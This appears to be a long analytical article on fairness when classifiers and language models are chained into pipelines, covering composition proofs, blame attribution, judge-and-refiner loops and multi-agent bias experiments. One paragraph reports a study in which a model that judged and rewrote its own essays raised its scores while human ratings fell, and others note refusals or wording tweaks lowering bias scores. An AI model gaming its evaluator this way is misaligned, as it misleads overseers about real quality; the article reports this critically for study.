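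Something like this could happen at a real bank. If people in one group tend to have salaried jobs, the same job may give them both a payslip and a stable address, while in the other group the two kinds of evidence may be mostly unrelated. An auditor who tests each checker alone would find that it passes 50% of each group. The auditor could find the problem by counting how many people in each group pass both checkers, but that requires running the whole pipeline.

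A group measure can also show a violation that few people would care about. Dwork and Ilvento describe one group in which everyone has a 75% chance of success, and another in which half have a 100% chance and half have 50%, so both groups average 75%. If everyone gets two attempts and needs only one success, the group rates become 93.75% and 87.5%. The groups no longer have parity, even though individuals' chances are closer together than before.

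### Unfair parts in a fair system

Dwork and Ilvento often use the example of online advertising, where a page has room for one advertisement. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to advertise to each of them 50% of the time. A seller of household goods, who outbids the employer whenever both bid, bids for the first person 60% of the time and for the second 20% of the time. The job advertisement then reaches the first person with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The employer treated them identically, but the seller's bidding made the first person half as likely to see the job advertisement. Conversely, a component that looks unfair on its own may be what makes the system fair.

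The employer can correct this by bidding for the second person only 25% of the time, so that both see the advertisement with probability 20%. An auditor who looked at the employer alone would then see it treating equally qualified people unequally and might order it to stop. In general, the later stage lowers everyone else's chance of the outcome to match that of the person least likely to reach that stage. The method works when everyone has some chance of reaching that stage and no other stage can grant the outcome. Its drawbacks are that it equalizes chances by taking opportunities away and becomes unfair again as soon as the household seller changes its bids.

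A cruder correction can satisfy the auditor without removing the harm. If the household seller wants new mothers in particular, the employer may notice that its advertisement reaches too few women and bid more for all women. The additional women it reaches are mostly not mothers, so the overall rates for men and women match while mothers still rarely see the job. The employer may be unable to detect this because its data doesn't record who has children. A fraud filter could have the same effect as the household seller by removing some kinds of applicant before a loan judge sees them.

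Language models can also produce a joint result that is better than its parts. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two models negotiate over how to allocate resources to patients. Without fine-tuning either model, they used retrieved texts to steer one towards an ethical framework, and in some runs they prompted the other to favour demographic groups over clinical need. Neither model's own allocation was ethically adequate, but the final joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. Like the advertising example, this shows that such an improvement is possible, but it doesn't justify adding a biased model to a pipeline in the hope that the others compensate.

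### When a stage compares people with one another

So far each decision has concerned one person. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies pipelines in which one stage selects a set of people and the next gives them scores that may depend on who else is in the set. Its main example is a company that hires a team and later promotes the team's best performer.

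They require the selection to be individually fair. They also require the scoring to be fair within each team: if f(C, u) is the score of person u in team C, then

|f(C, u) − f(C, v)| ≤ D(u, v) for all u and v in C

Fair hiring and fair scoring within each team do not limit how differently the scorer may treat two similar people in different teams. Suppose the company divides all the candidates into fixed teams and hires one team by a lottery that gives every candidate the same chance. The scorer gives everyone in one favoured team a 1 and everyone in the other teams a 0. It treats members of the same team alike, yet two identical people in different teams can receive the highest and lowest possible scores once hired. Dwork and colleagues mean this when they say that unfairness can be arbitrary with only two stages.

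Ordinary competition has a milder version of the same effect. In one worked example, Alice and Frank are equally qualified, each rated 0.8. Alice's team includes another person rated 0.8 and one rated 0.7, so her chance of promotion is 35%. Frank's nearest rival is rated 0.6, so his chance is 57%. That rival has a 36% chance, while Alice's teammate rated 0.7 has only a 25% chance.

Good intentions don't prevent this. A company might put talented minority employees on the same team so that they can support one another, but then they compete with one another for promotion. If it instead makes each of them the only top performer on a weaker team, their chances of promotion improve, but they lose money if bonuses depend on the team's average performance.

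A malicious company could treat minority employees even more unfairly by putting each one on a team with a slightly better majority employee. An audit of average team quality would show no difference between the two, because they are on the same team. But a rule that promotes the best performer on each team would never choose the minority employee. Requiring fair scoring within each team reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

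Another simple audit fails because it counts rejected candidates as unpromoted. Suppose two similar candidates each have a 10% chance of being hired, but their chances of promotion once hired differ by 50 percentage points. The audit finds a gap of only five points (0.1 × 50). The appropriate figure depends on whether being hired matters in itself. If the first stage is instead a shortlist that leads straight to a decision, the five-point figure may be right.

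Dwork and colleagues propose designing the selection stage around a written policy for the scoring stage. The policy describes how much a person's score may change with the group they are in. For example, it might require that if a similar person replaces a team member, the scorer treats the replacement almost as it treated the original member. The selector must then give similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of group. The designers can later change the scoring without redoing the selection, as long as the new scoring follows the policy.

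Some scoring rules give equal applicants unequal average scores under any fair selector. For example, a selector picks two of three equal applicants, a, b and c. The scorer gives both members of the pair 0 if the pair is a and b, 1 if it is a and c, and 0.5 if it is b and c. A fair selector has to pick each pair a third of the time, so the average score when selected is 0.5 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.75 for c.

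The easy case is the useful one for a loan pipeline. If the judge scores each file independently, any individually fair selection stage combines safely with it in this sense, though the widening from repeated pass-or-fail checks can still occur. The harder case applies if the judge ranks a batch of files or has a quota of approvals. It also applies if the judge's prompt still contains earlier applicants' files, even if its builders never meant it to compare them.

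### Which assumptions survive

The proofs need a distance measure, and there is no agreed one for loan files written in ordinary language. Dwork and Ilvento call this the main practical barrier to using individual fairness. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose model can't meet a rigorous standard of fairness across all the populations and purposes it serves, partly because fairness doesn't carry over when developers combine models. A pipeline that handles only van loans has a narrower problem, and Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating fairness in specific contexts like this one.

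The proofs also assume that each classifier's chance of approving a given person is fixed, and they usually multiply these chances as though the random choices were independent. In a checking pipeline, the judge may read the critic's comment before deciding, so its chance of passing the courier's file depends on what the critic wrote. Multiplying two separately measured pass rates can then give a combined rate that is too high or too low. The chances can also change whenever someone edits a prompt or the supplier updates a model.

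Deleting group membership from the file helps even less here than it did with the car insurer, because language models readily infer age, sex and location from text, as Anthis and colleagues point out. A critic could pass on such clues in its summary even if it never names a group.

These failures weaken the theory's corrections more than its warnings. The employer's correction in the advertising example depends on knowing exact rates, and it will go wrong if they drift. The warning depends on much less. Fair parts can form an unfair whole even when every assumption holds, so it is unsafe to presume that the whole is fair when the assumptions fail.

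An auditor therefore has to test the final decisions and can then work backwards. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes such a procedure for a system that moderates multimedia content. For each language group, the auditor computes how often the system flags acceptable items and how often it passes items it should flag. The auditor tests whether the largest difference between groups is statistically significant, then repeats the comparison at two earlier stages. The procedure needs only logged decisions and correct labels, so an outsider can run it without access to the models. It could help locate a disparity, but the overlap example shows why finding none at the separate checkers wouldn't rule one out in the whole pipeline. In lending, the procedure would also be limited because repayment records are missing for rejected applicants.

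### Three reviewers with a shared blind spot

Builders often respond to doubts about one checker by adding more and taking a vote, but correlated errors limit how much this helps.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faulty drafts, and a majority must object before the pipeline blocks a draft. A fault gets through if at least two reviewers miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability is

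3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The majority vote has cut the miss rate from 20% to 10.4%. Now suppose that all three checkers miss the same 15% of faults, perhaps because none of them handles income from self-employment correctly. Each still misses 20% of all faults, so on the other 85% each misses 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. If those remaining misses are independent, the majority misses about 1% of that 85%, which is 0.8% of all faults. Adding the shared 15% gives the vote a miss rate of 15.8%.

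| Rule for blocking a faulty draft | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed with the shared 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Any one of three objects | 0.8% | 15.0% |

In the shared case, the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is about 0.71. Adding reviewers barely helps, and no number of them can bring the rate below 15%. Letting any single reviewer block a draft can't do so either, and it adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound drafts, independently of the others, three reviewers will block 27% of sound drafts.

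The shared blind spot can also be a fairness problem. Suppose the reviewers share it only for faults in group B's files, and miss faults in group A's files independently. Each reviewer misses 20% of the faults in each group, so separate audits find no bias. But the majority vote misses 10.4% of the faults in group A's files and 15.8% in group B's. This is the overlap problem again, with errors in place of passes. Whether real models share their mistakes to a similar degree has to be measured.

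### Dividing the blame

It is hard to say which checker to blame when no single one is unfair, or when no single one caused a mistake. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) treats blame as the division of a loss among cooperating agents. The loss Δ is the difference between the best result the agents could achieve together and the result expected from their present behaviour. For any set S of agents, Δ_S is the largest improvement possible if only the agents in S changed their behaviour.

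The counterfactual method gives each agent a share equal to Δ_i, the improvement that agent could bring about alone. The Shapley method, named after a concept in game theory, imagines correcting the agents one at a time in a random order. An agent's share is the average improvement at the moment of its own correction. For a generator g and a judge j, the generator's Shapley share is

½ [Δ_g + (Δ_gj − Δ_j)]

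Suppose the courier's wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 100. The two methods can then give very different answers.

| What would have saved the loan | Counterfactual shares (generator, judge) | Shapley shares (generator, judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting either model | 100, 100 | 50, 50 |
| Correcting both, but not either alone | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

The counterfactual method assigns twice the loss in one case and none of it in the other. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with four simple agents, none of them language models. The counterfactual shares added up to more than the loss when any one agent could have fixed the result, and they were all zero when the fix needed two agents. The Shapley shares always added up to the loss.

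Shapley shares have a different defect, which is that they can't meet four reasonable requirements at once. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no other method can either. The shares should add up to the loss. Agents that contribute equally to the loss should get equal blame. An agent whose correction would never help, alone or alongside others, should get none. And an agent shouldn't get more blame for changing its behaviour if the others don't change theirs and the result is at least as good.

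Suppose a correct decision requires the generator to cite the courier's deposits and the judge to accept them as income, but the judge never does.

- If the generator cites the deposits, correcting it would never help, so it gets no blame and the judge gets all 100.
- If the generator leaves them out, only correcting both models would help. They contribute equally, so each gets 50.
- With this judge, the courier gets the same refusal either way. The generator's two ways of behaving are equally good in their results, so the last requirement demands the same blame for both. But 0 is not 50.

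Most people would probably give up the last requirement, since leaving out the deposits is a fault even when it makes no difference. Another of the simulations shows a drawback of giving it up. One agent steers through a grid and the other can override it for a fee, much as an approver can override a generator. The overriding agent bases its decisions on a model of how the other behaves. Under the Shapley method, the overriding agent's blame was not lowest when its model was accurate. That may not matter to an engineer who only wants to find a part to repair, but an engineer who uses blame scores to train the checkers would risk rewarding an approver for misjudging the generator.

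Triantafyllou and colleagues offer a compromise called average participation. It splits each Δ_S equally among the members of S that can affect the loss, then averages over all possible sets. It never assigns more than the total loss, but it can assign much less. With two models, it gives each 50 in the first row of the table and about 17 in the second, where two-thirds of the loss goes unassigned.

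Investigators also rarely know exactly how each agent behaves. The paper therefore adds a requirement that uncertainty alone must never increase an agent's blame. The requirement is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. Investigators can meet it by computing an agent's share of the blame under every plausible account of the agents' behaviour and taking the lowest. This method assigns less total blame as uncertainty grows.

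All of this concerns average performance, but the courier's complaint is about a single refusal. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) is closer to that case. It analyzes which decisions caused a specific event when each agent sees only part of the situation, like a critic that reads the draft without the file.

The formulas still rest on assumptions that a pipeline of language models doesn't meet. The 2021 paper requires a finite list of situations and actions, a known score for every result, and a best possible policy to compare against. Nobody can specify the best possible critic when its output may be any text. An investigator can instead replace a model's output with a corrected version and rerun the rest of the pipeline. The blame assigned to that model then depends on the correction. A one-line note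 about the deposits might leave the judge's verdict unchanged when a full recalculation of income would change it. Calculating Shapley shares for five models requires results for all 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected outputs, with several runs of each because the outputs vary.

The formulas also divide the loss only among the agents the analyst lists. If the judge ignored the courier's deposits because a bank employee had written that rule into its prompt, the formulas would assign the employee's share of the blame to the judge unless the analyst had also listed the employee.

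## Experiments with fairness judges and rewriting loops

*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, dated 2027 but for a 2026 workshop) tested whether a language model can recognise an unfair sentence and whether another model can then repair it. Proofs about combined classifiers don't answer these questions. The pipeline used two small general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which were prompted to act as generator, judge and refiner without fine-tuning.

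### From company documents to guidelines

Parziale and colleagues took the judge's criteria from OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They searched both documents by hand for passages on ethics, restated these as ethical concepts, and turned each concept into one guideline. This gave 9 guidelines from OpenAI's document and 16 from Anthropic's. They removed duplicates, vague statements and principles outside their subject, which left 15.

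In one of their worked examples, the meaning shifts between the source passage and the final guideline. The source, an OpenAI passage, covers classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. The researchers' concept forbids judging a person on sensitive attributes or "irrelevant personal traits". The final guideline, G1, drops the word "irrelevant" and forbids evaluating anyone on "sensitive attributes, personal traits, or social behavior". Taken literally, G1 rules out a reference letter that recommends a nurse for being patient. G1 was one of the two guidelines violated most often in nearly every configuration, perhaps partly because it is so broad.

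Some of the other guidelines, such as the bans on defamation and on encouraging emotional dependency, have little to do with fairness between groups. None requires comparing the answers that different people receive.

### A judge without the question

The judge receives only the generator's answer and the 15 guidelines. Parziale and colleagues withhold the user's prompt and the earlier conversation to keep them from influencing the verdict. For example, a user's clever argument for a stereotype might persuade the generator, but the judge doesn't see it. The judge labels the answer SAFE or UNSAFE, and for each violation it names the guideline, quotes the sentence or phrase at fault and gives a reason.

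Because the judge sees only the answer, it can misjudge replies that depend on the question. Suppose a manager asks whether older employees are too slow to learn new software, and the generator replies, "Yes, usually." The reply mentions no group, so the judge has no grounds to fail it. The judge could also fail a useful answer, such as a list of stereotypes for a teacher who asked which ones pupils should learn to recognise. Two of the guidelines also concern how the generator handles a user's instructions or pressure, which the judge cannot see.

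The refiner receives much more: the user's prompt, the current answer, the judge's findings and the earlier versions that failed. The prompt is there to keep the answer on topic, and the failed versions are there to keep the refiner from repeating them. The rewriting continues until the judge returns SAFE. Parziale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of rounds in real products, but they set no limit in the experiment because they wanted to see how long the repairs would take.

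### Prompts selected for failure

The prompts came from *SCOPE* (2026), a dataset by several of the same researchers. It contains 120,640 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in a pair differ only in the group they name. Parziale and colleagues separated the pairs and drew 360 single prompts, ten for each combination of nine kinds of bias and four kinds of request.

The researchers then made the prompts harder. GPT-4o mini answered each one, and Claude judged the answer. If Claude judged it SAFE, GPT-4o mini rewrote the prompt, for example to ask for a group's typical characteristics or for differences between groups. A prompt entered the test set as soon as Claude judged an answer UNSAFE, and was discarded if five answers in a row were SAFE. The researchers kept 262 prompts and discarded 98.

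If Claude failed to notice unfair answers from GPT-4o mini to some of the 98 discarded prompts, this procedure removed the cases that would have shown what Claude misses. The selection may also have made the original set of 360 prompts less balanced. Prompts about physical appearance and age drew many of the violations, but a larger share of them may also have been kept.

### Eight assignments of two models

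Parziale and colleagues ran all eight possible assignments of two models to three roles on the 262 prompts. In this table, GPT means GPT-4o mini and Claude means Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Judge | Generator | Refiner | Violations counted | Average checks per prompt | Most checks for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | GPT | 621 | 2.20 | 9 |
| GPT | GPT | Claude | 613 | 2.10 | 40 |
| GPT | Claude | GPT | 1,763 | 4.03 | 144 |
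| GPT | Claude | Claude | 675 | 2.15 | 7 |
| Claude | GPT | GPT | 398 | 1.76 | 5 |
| Claude | GPT | Claude | 368 | 1.70 | 3 |
| Claude | Claude | GPT | 445 | 1.74 | 10 |
| Claude | Claude | Claude | 221 | 1.37 | 5 |

The paper calls the checks "iterations", and the first iteration must be the judge's initial check. If it were a rewrite, all 262 prompts would have failed at least once, but the all-Claude pipeline recorded only 221 violations.

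The choice of judge makes the most consistent difference to the number of violations counted. The GPT judge counted 613 to 1,763 violations per pipeline, compared with 221 to 445 for the Claude judge. With the same generator and refiner, the GPT judge counted 1.6 to 4 times as many as the Claude judge.

Parziale and colleagues put more weight on whether a pipeline mixes model families. They write that the two single-family pipelines had the fewest violations, but the all-GPT pipeline had the third-highest count of the eight. They also suggest that GPT-4o mini is stricter with Claude's answers, which would fit evidence that models favour their own family. However, GPT-4o mini was strict with its own answers too.

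The totals exaggerate the differences because the researchers add up violations over all the rounds. If a judge objects to the same phrase in ten successive drafts, that counts as ten violations. Dividing each total by the number of failed checks gives between 2.0 and 2.3 violations per failure in all eight pipelines, so the totals mostly reflect how many times drafts failed. For example, in two of the pipelines Claude wrote the first answers and GPT-4o mini judged them, so both should have started with similar numbers of violations. The only difference in their design was the refiner, but one finished with 675 violations and the other with 1,763.

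A single prompt accounts for a large part of the 1,763 violations. It failed 143 checks before passing the 144th. At that pipeline's average rate, it would have added over 300 violations, more than the all-Claude pipeline recorded for all 262 prompts.

First checks give a fairer comparison of the judges because no rewriting has happened yet. In the all-GPT pipeline, 43 of the 262 answers (16%) passed the first check. When Claude judged GPT-4o mini's answers, at least 24% passed with one refiner and at least 30% with the other. A prompt that fails its first check needs at least two checks, so an average of 1.76 checks per prompt means that at least 24% passed the first. When Claude wrote the answers, 68% passed Claude's first check in the all-Claude pipeline, while at most half passed GPT-4o mini's.

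The GPT judge was thus stricter from the start, even though the selection of prompts favored the opposite result. The test set contained only prompts for which Claude had failed one of GPT-4o mini's answers. When GPT-4o mini answered these prompts again and Claude judged the answers, at least about a quarter passed, so either the answers or the verdicts had changed between runs.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether a stricter judge catches more unfairness or raises more false alarms.

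### What 100% compliance means

The loop stops only when the judge returns SAFE, so any pipeline that finishes will score 100% compliance. All eight did, which Parziale and colleagues present as evidence that the repairs work. The number of rounds is more informative, because it shows how hard it was for the refiner to satisfy the judge. With a limit of five checks, three of the Claude-judged pipelines would have had no failures, but every GPT-judged pipeline would have had some.

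An unlimited loop also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a faulty draft 2% of the time, and the refiner never fixes the fault. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the draft gets through within ten checks is 18%, and within 144 checks it is almost 95%. The prompt that needed 144 checks may therefore have ended with a faulty answer that the judge passed by mistake.

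*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran a general model, GPT-5.4 mini, twice as a judge on the same 200 responses, and 6% of its stereotype labels changed, mostly in borderline cases. A rewriting loop retries every failure and never rechecks a pass, so this inconsistency increases the number of passes.

A human check would not take long. For *Redirected, Not Removed*, two of the researchers labelled 150 responses, and the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges in the fairness loop, and found that it agreed with people in every case checked on one benchmark. On another, a majority vote between GPT-4o mini and two moderation tools agreed with people 94% of the time, but the reported kappa of 0.7 (a measure of agreement beyond chance) implies that chance alone would have produced about 80%. These judges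 also had an easier task, because matching a response to a prepared answer or choosing between two labels leaves much less room for disagreement than applying 15 broad guidelines.

Human ratings can also show whether a loop is improving the text or only raising the judge's scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both judge and rewrite 23 college application essays for five rounds, without fine-tuning. Three people rated each version against the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 gap was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. This gives some support for withholding context from a fairness judge.

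The refiner also needs a verdict that shows whether its rewrites are improving. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) studied loops that transcribe tables and found that the judge guiding them gave both outputs the same score in 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs whose outputs differed. A fairness verdict of SAFE or UNSAFE is even coarser, though the judge's written findings may partly compensate.

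Parziale and colleagues don't measure whether the answers stayed useful. A refusal would satisfy all 15 guidelines, and the judge isn't shown the user's question, so it couldn't detect that the question went unanswered.

### Two answers that each pass

Even a perfect judge would miss one of the most common forms of discrimination, which is treating two otherwise identical people differently, if it evaluated answers one at a time. In this invented example, two couriers with the same experience ask a chatbot what salary to request from a delivery company, in messages that are identical except for their names.

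| Name | Answer |
|---|---|
| Daniel | "Ask for $52,000. With your record, you could hold out for $56,000." |
| Danielle | "Ask for $49,000. With your record, you could hold out for $51,000." |

Neither answer mentions sex or contains a stereotype, and both give reasonable advice, so the judge would pass both. The unfairness is in the difference between them, which a judge cannot detect if it reads one answer at a time.

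Real models behave this way. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) put 80,000 such queries to four models, and all four recommended higher salaries for candidates with male names than for identical candidates with female names. The negotiating ranges they recommended were also an average of $2,961 wider for men. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a model can pass every test of how it describes social groups and still give some users vaguer career guidance or worse medical advice.

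SCOPE could have supported a test for this because its prompts came in matched pairs, but separating them removed the comparison. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work led by Parziale, describes a testing tool that keeps pairs together. One pair consists of a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and the same question about straight men. A pipeline could swap the groups in the same way and give the judge both answers, though this would at least double the computation needed for generation.

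In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested a judge of this kind on ChatGPT. They replayed users' opening messages under different names and had a language model look for harmful stereotypes in the paired answers. Its ratings matched human raters' closely for gender, but less closely for race. To allow for chance variation, they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. Some differences, such as simpler language for one group, became detectable only across several thousand chats. A paired judge inside a pipeline could catch Danielle's lower salary, but it would probably miss a slight difference in tone.

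Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, tested a rewriting pipeline with 15 pairs of equivalent sentences, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. They asked three general models, without fine-tuning, to draw conclusions about the writer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences and 8 of the 15 standard ones.

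A judge model then scored all the answers for bias from 1 to 10. Haiku's answers about the African American English sentences scored 2.03 points worse on average. Adding a critic and a reviser reduced this gap to 0.38. The gap fell from 1.19 to 0.51 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.25 to about zero for Phi-4 Mini. Telling Llama to act as an unbiased analyst, without a critic, widened its gap to 1.47.

Ullasci and colleagues call their results exploratory, and the scores again come from a model, with no human check. Their study also shows how refusals can improve a score. Haiku got its lowest bias scores when it reasoned step by step without a critic, but it had begun refusing to assign adjectives or names at all.

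### Checkers scored against correct answers

Some studies use data with known answers, so they can show the drawbacks of checking. Huang and Fan (2025), in *Structured Reasoning for Fairness*, built a pipeline that detects biased statements but does not rewrite them. A checker classifies each statement as fact or opinion, a second model rates its bias as high or low, and a third writes a justification. All three are GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Huang and Fan compared the pipeline with a single GPT-4o prompt on 1,500 labelled statements.

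| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| Share of biased statements it caught | 83.9% | 51.8% |
| Share of its bias flags that were correct | 32.8% | 49.4% |

Huang and Fan emphasise the pipeline's 13-point gain in accuracy. But judging from the figures, only about 15% of the statements were biased, so a program that never flagged anything would also have scored about 85%. In rough numbers, the single prompt caught 188 of 224 biased statements and raised 385 false alarms, while the pipeline caught 116 and raised 119. The pipeline would suit an editor with little time for false alarms, but it would be a poor choice for a bank that wants to find discriminatory letters.

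The pipeline's justifications are meant to provide transparency, but the published example contradicts itself. It records a verdict of unbiased alongside a "high" bias score and an explanation of why the statement is biased. Under the pipeline's rule, a high score should produce a verdict of biased. The single prompt's record has the same fault, so the researchers may have stored or printed the labels incorrectly.

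*STARDTOX*, by Tahmasebi, Nikzad and colleagues, measured both bias and accuracy in a rewriting loop. They used GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, on 1,100 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions contain enough information to answer them, and for the others the correct answer is usually "unknown".

| | Clear questions: accuracy | Clear questions: bias score | Ambiguous questions: accuracy | Ambiguous questions: bias score |
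|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 83.97% | 9.47 | 32.70% | 58.07 |
| After two rounds | 71.75% | 1.14 | 17.61% | 16.14 |

The abstract describes these results as a reduction in bias "without sacrificing accuracy", but accuracy fell by 12 points on the clear questions and 15 on the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous questions are more worrying because over 80% of the answers were wrong after two rounds, which mostly means that the model picked a person when it should have said that it couldn't tell. It was guessing about people even more often than before the loop, and the bias score probably fell because more of these guesses went against the stereotype and balanced the ones that followed it.

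In a separate test, the same system completed sentences with moderately toxic openings, and the average toxicity of its completions fell from 12.09% to 5.1%. Fluency stayed above 90%. Tahmasebi and colleagues used the same scorer, the Perspective API, to decide when a completion needed rewriting and to grade the final result. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect wording that gets a lower score from the Perspective API without being less toxic.

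The best evidence that a checker can make answers fairer without reducing their accuracy comes from Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*. They tested three models that had not been fine-tuned for the task on questions about apps' privacy policies that experts had already answered. One model translates the question from a dialect into Standard American English, and another answers it from the policy. The first then checks the answer against the original question and can send it back for revision up to twice.

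For GPT-4o mini, the largest gap in F1 score between any two of the six reported varieties of English fell from 0.093 to 0.025. (F1 combines the share of correct answers the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.) The rise from 0.394 to 0.601 highlighted in the abstract is for questions in Standard American English, which needed no translation. Something other than dialect must explain most of that gain, perhaps the more detailed prompts or the extra computation. Adding eight worked examples to a single model's prompt raised the Standard American English score to 0.605 but reduced the gap only to 0.058. Translation and checking therefore seem to have improved fairness more than better prompting alone did.

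Klisura and colleagues also counted how often the checker's overrides repaired a wrong answer and how often they harmed a correct one. Without worked examples, the checker overrode 23% of the first answers. About 63% of these overrides were repairs and 24% were harms, or roughly 146 repairs and 55 harms per 1,000 questions. With worked examples, 72% were repairs and 19% were harms.

The pipeline narrowed the gap between dialects in 11 of the 12 comparisons across models, datasets and prompts. The exception was DeepSeek-R1 with worked examples, where the gap grew from 0.064 to 0.073. But a program, rather than dialect speakers, produced the test questions by applying fixed grammatical rules to standard English, and reversing those rules may be easier for a model than understanding what dialect speakers write.

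## Experiments on bias in joint decisions

A rewriting loop can remove a stereotype from a letter without changing who gets the loan. Other experiments test the decision by having several models reach one verdict about a person and comparing verdicts across groups of people. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested 20 groups of models this way on two financial tasks. Most of the researchers work for the payments company Visa.

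### Models that discuss until they agree

In the income task, the models read a short description of a person, including age, sex, education and occupation, and predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the credit task, they read ten solved examples and then predict whether a German bank customer is a high credit risk. Madigan and colleagues used ten general models from five companies and fine-tuned none of them. They built 12 groups of models for the income task and 8 for the credit task. They describe each group as three different models, although their full results seem to list four or five models for three of the income groups.

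The groups used two discussion formats. In Memory, each model read what the others had written and suggested refinements. In Collective Refinement, the models first answered separately, then revised their answers after reading one another's drafts. A discussion ended when all the models agreed. In the rare cases where they hadn't agreed after five rounds, the last model's answer became the group's answer.

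The researchers measured bias as the size of the gap between men and women on a score, such as the share of correct predictions. They chose three of the income groups to show how differently discussions can turn out.

| Group | Accuracy gap of each model alone | Gap with Memory | Gap with Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
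| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The group with Mistral Nemo ended with a larger gap than any of its members had alone, and the group with Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with a smaller one. In the group with Grok 4, one member had a much larger gap than the other two, and discussion brought the gap down to their range. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from the bias of its members.

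To look for a pattern across all the groups, they compared each group with each of its members and calculated the proportional change:

(group's gap − member's gap) / member's gap

A value of 0.5 means the group's gap is 50% larger than the member's. For the income task, the changes were distributed as follows.

| Gap between men and women in | Median change | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
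| Accuracy | −3% | +38% | +129% |
| True-positive rate | −80% | +63% | +127% |
| False-positive rate | −12% | +221% | +656% |
| Precision | +6% | +418% | +921% |

Precision is the share of people predicted to earn over $50,000 who actually do. The gap in precision typically rose a little, while the other gaps typically fell. The paper's main warning is that a small share of the comparisons had very large increases, as shown in the right-hand columns.

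Madigan and colleagues call the typical falls modest, which is fair for accuracy, but an 80% fall in the true-positive gap is large. The groups that held discussions recognised high-earning men and high-earning women at much more similar rates than their members did alone. A lender that cared most about equal treatment of people who would repay might see the same table as a reason to use discussion.

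### How much of the change is real

The most extreme figures come largely from dividing by small numbers. The researchers write that discussion multiplied bias by up to ten in the worst cases. That figure comes from the group with Grok 4, where discussion had seemed to help. Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 0.023, and the group using Memory had a gap of 0.256, so the proportional change is (0.256 − 0.023)/0.023, or about 10. But Claude Sonnet 4, in the same group, had a precision gap of 0.277 by itself, so the group's gap was 8% smaller than Claude's.

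Something similar happened in the credit task. GPT-4o mini alone had an accuracy gap of 0.006, while a group that included it had a gap of 0.044, an increase of over 600%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another member of that group, had a gap of 0.052 alone. In both cases the group moved towards a member that was already biased, so these results don't show bias emerging among unbiased models.

Sampling error is a more basic problem. The income dataset covers 48,841 people, but the researchers scored only 1% of them, or 488. Suppose half were men and half women, and a model was right about 80% of the time for both. The standard error of the accuracy gap would then be

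√(0.8 × 0.2/244 + 0.8 × 0.2/244) ≈ 0.036

which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.07. An uneven split would make the margin wider. So would a measure such as precision, which counts only some of the 488.

That margin applies to a single gap. The changes are somewhat more reliable, because the groups and the single models scored the same people, so much of the chance variation cancels out. If discussion changed whether the answer was right for 5% of the people, about 24 of them, the margin on the change would be around ±0.04. The group with Mistral Nemo went from at most 0.115 to 0.136, a rise of 0.021 that about five people's verdicts could produce. The fall in the group with Gemini 2.5 Flash is just as small. Of the three examples, only the drop from Grok 4's 0.158 looks too large to be chance, and it is the least surprising, since two other models could outvote Grok 4.

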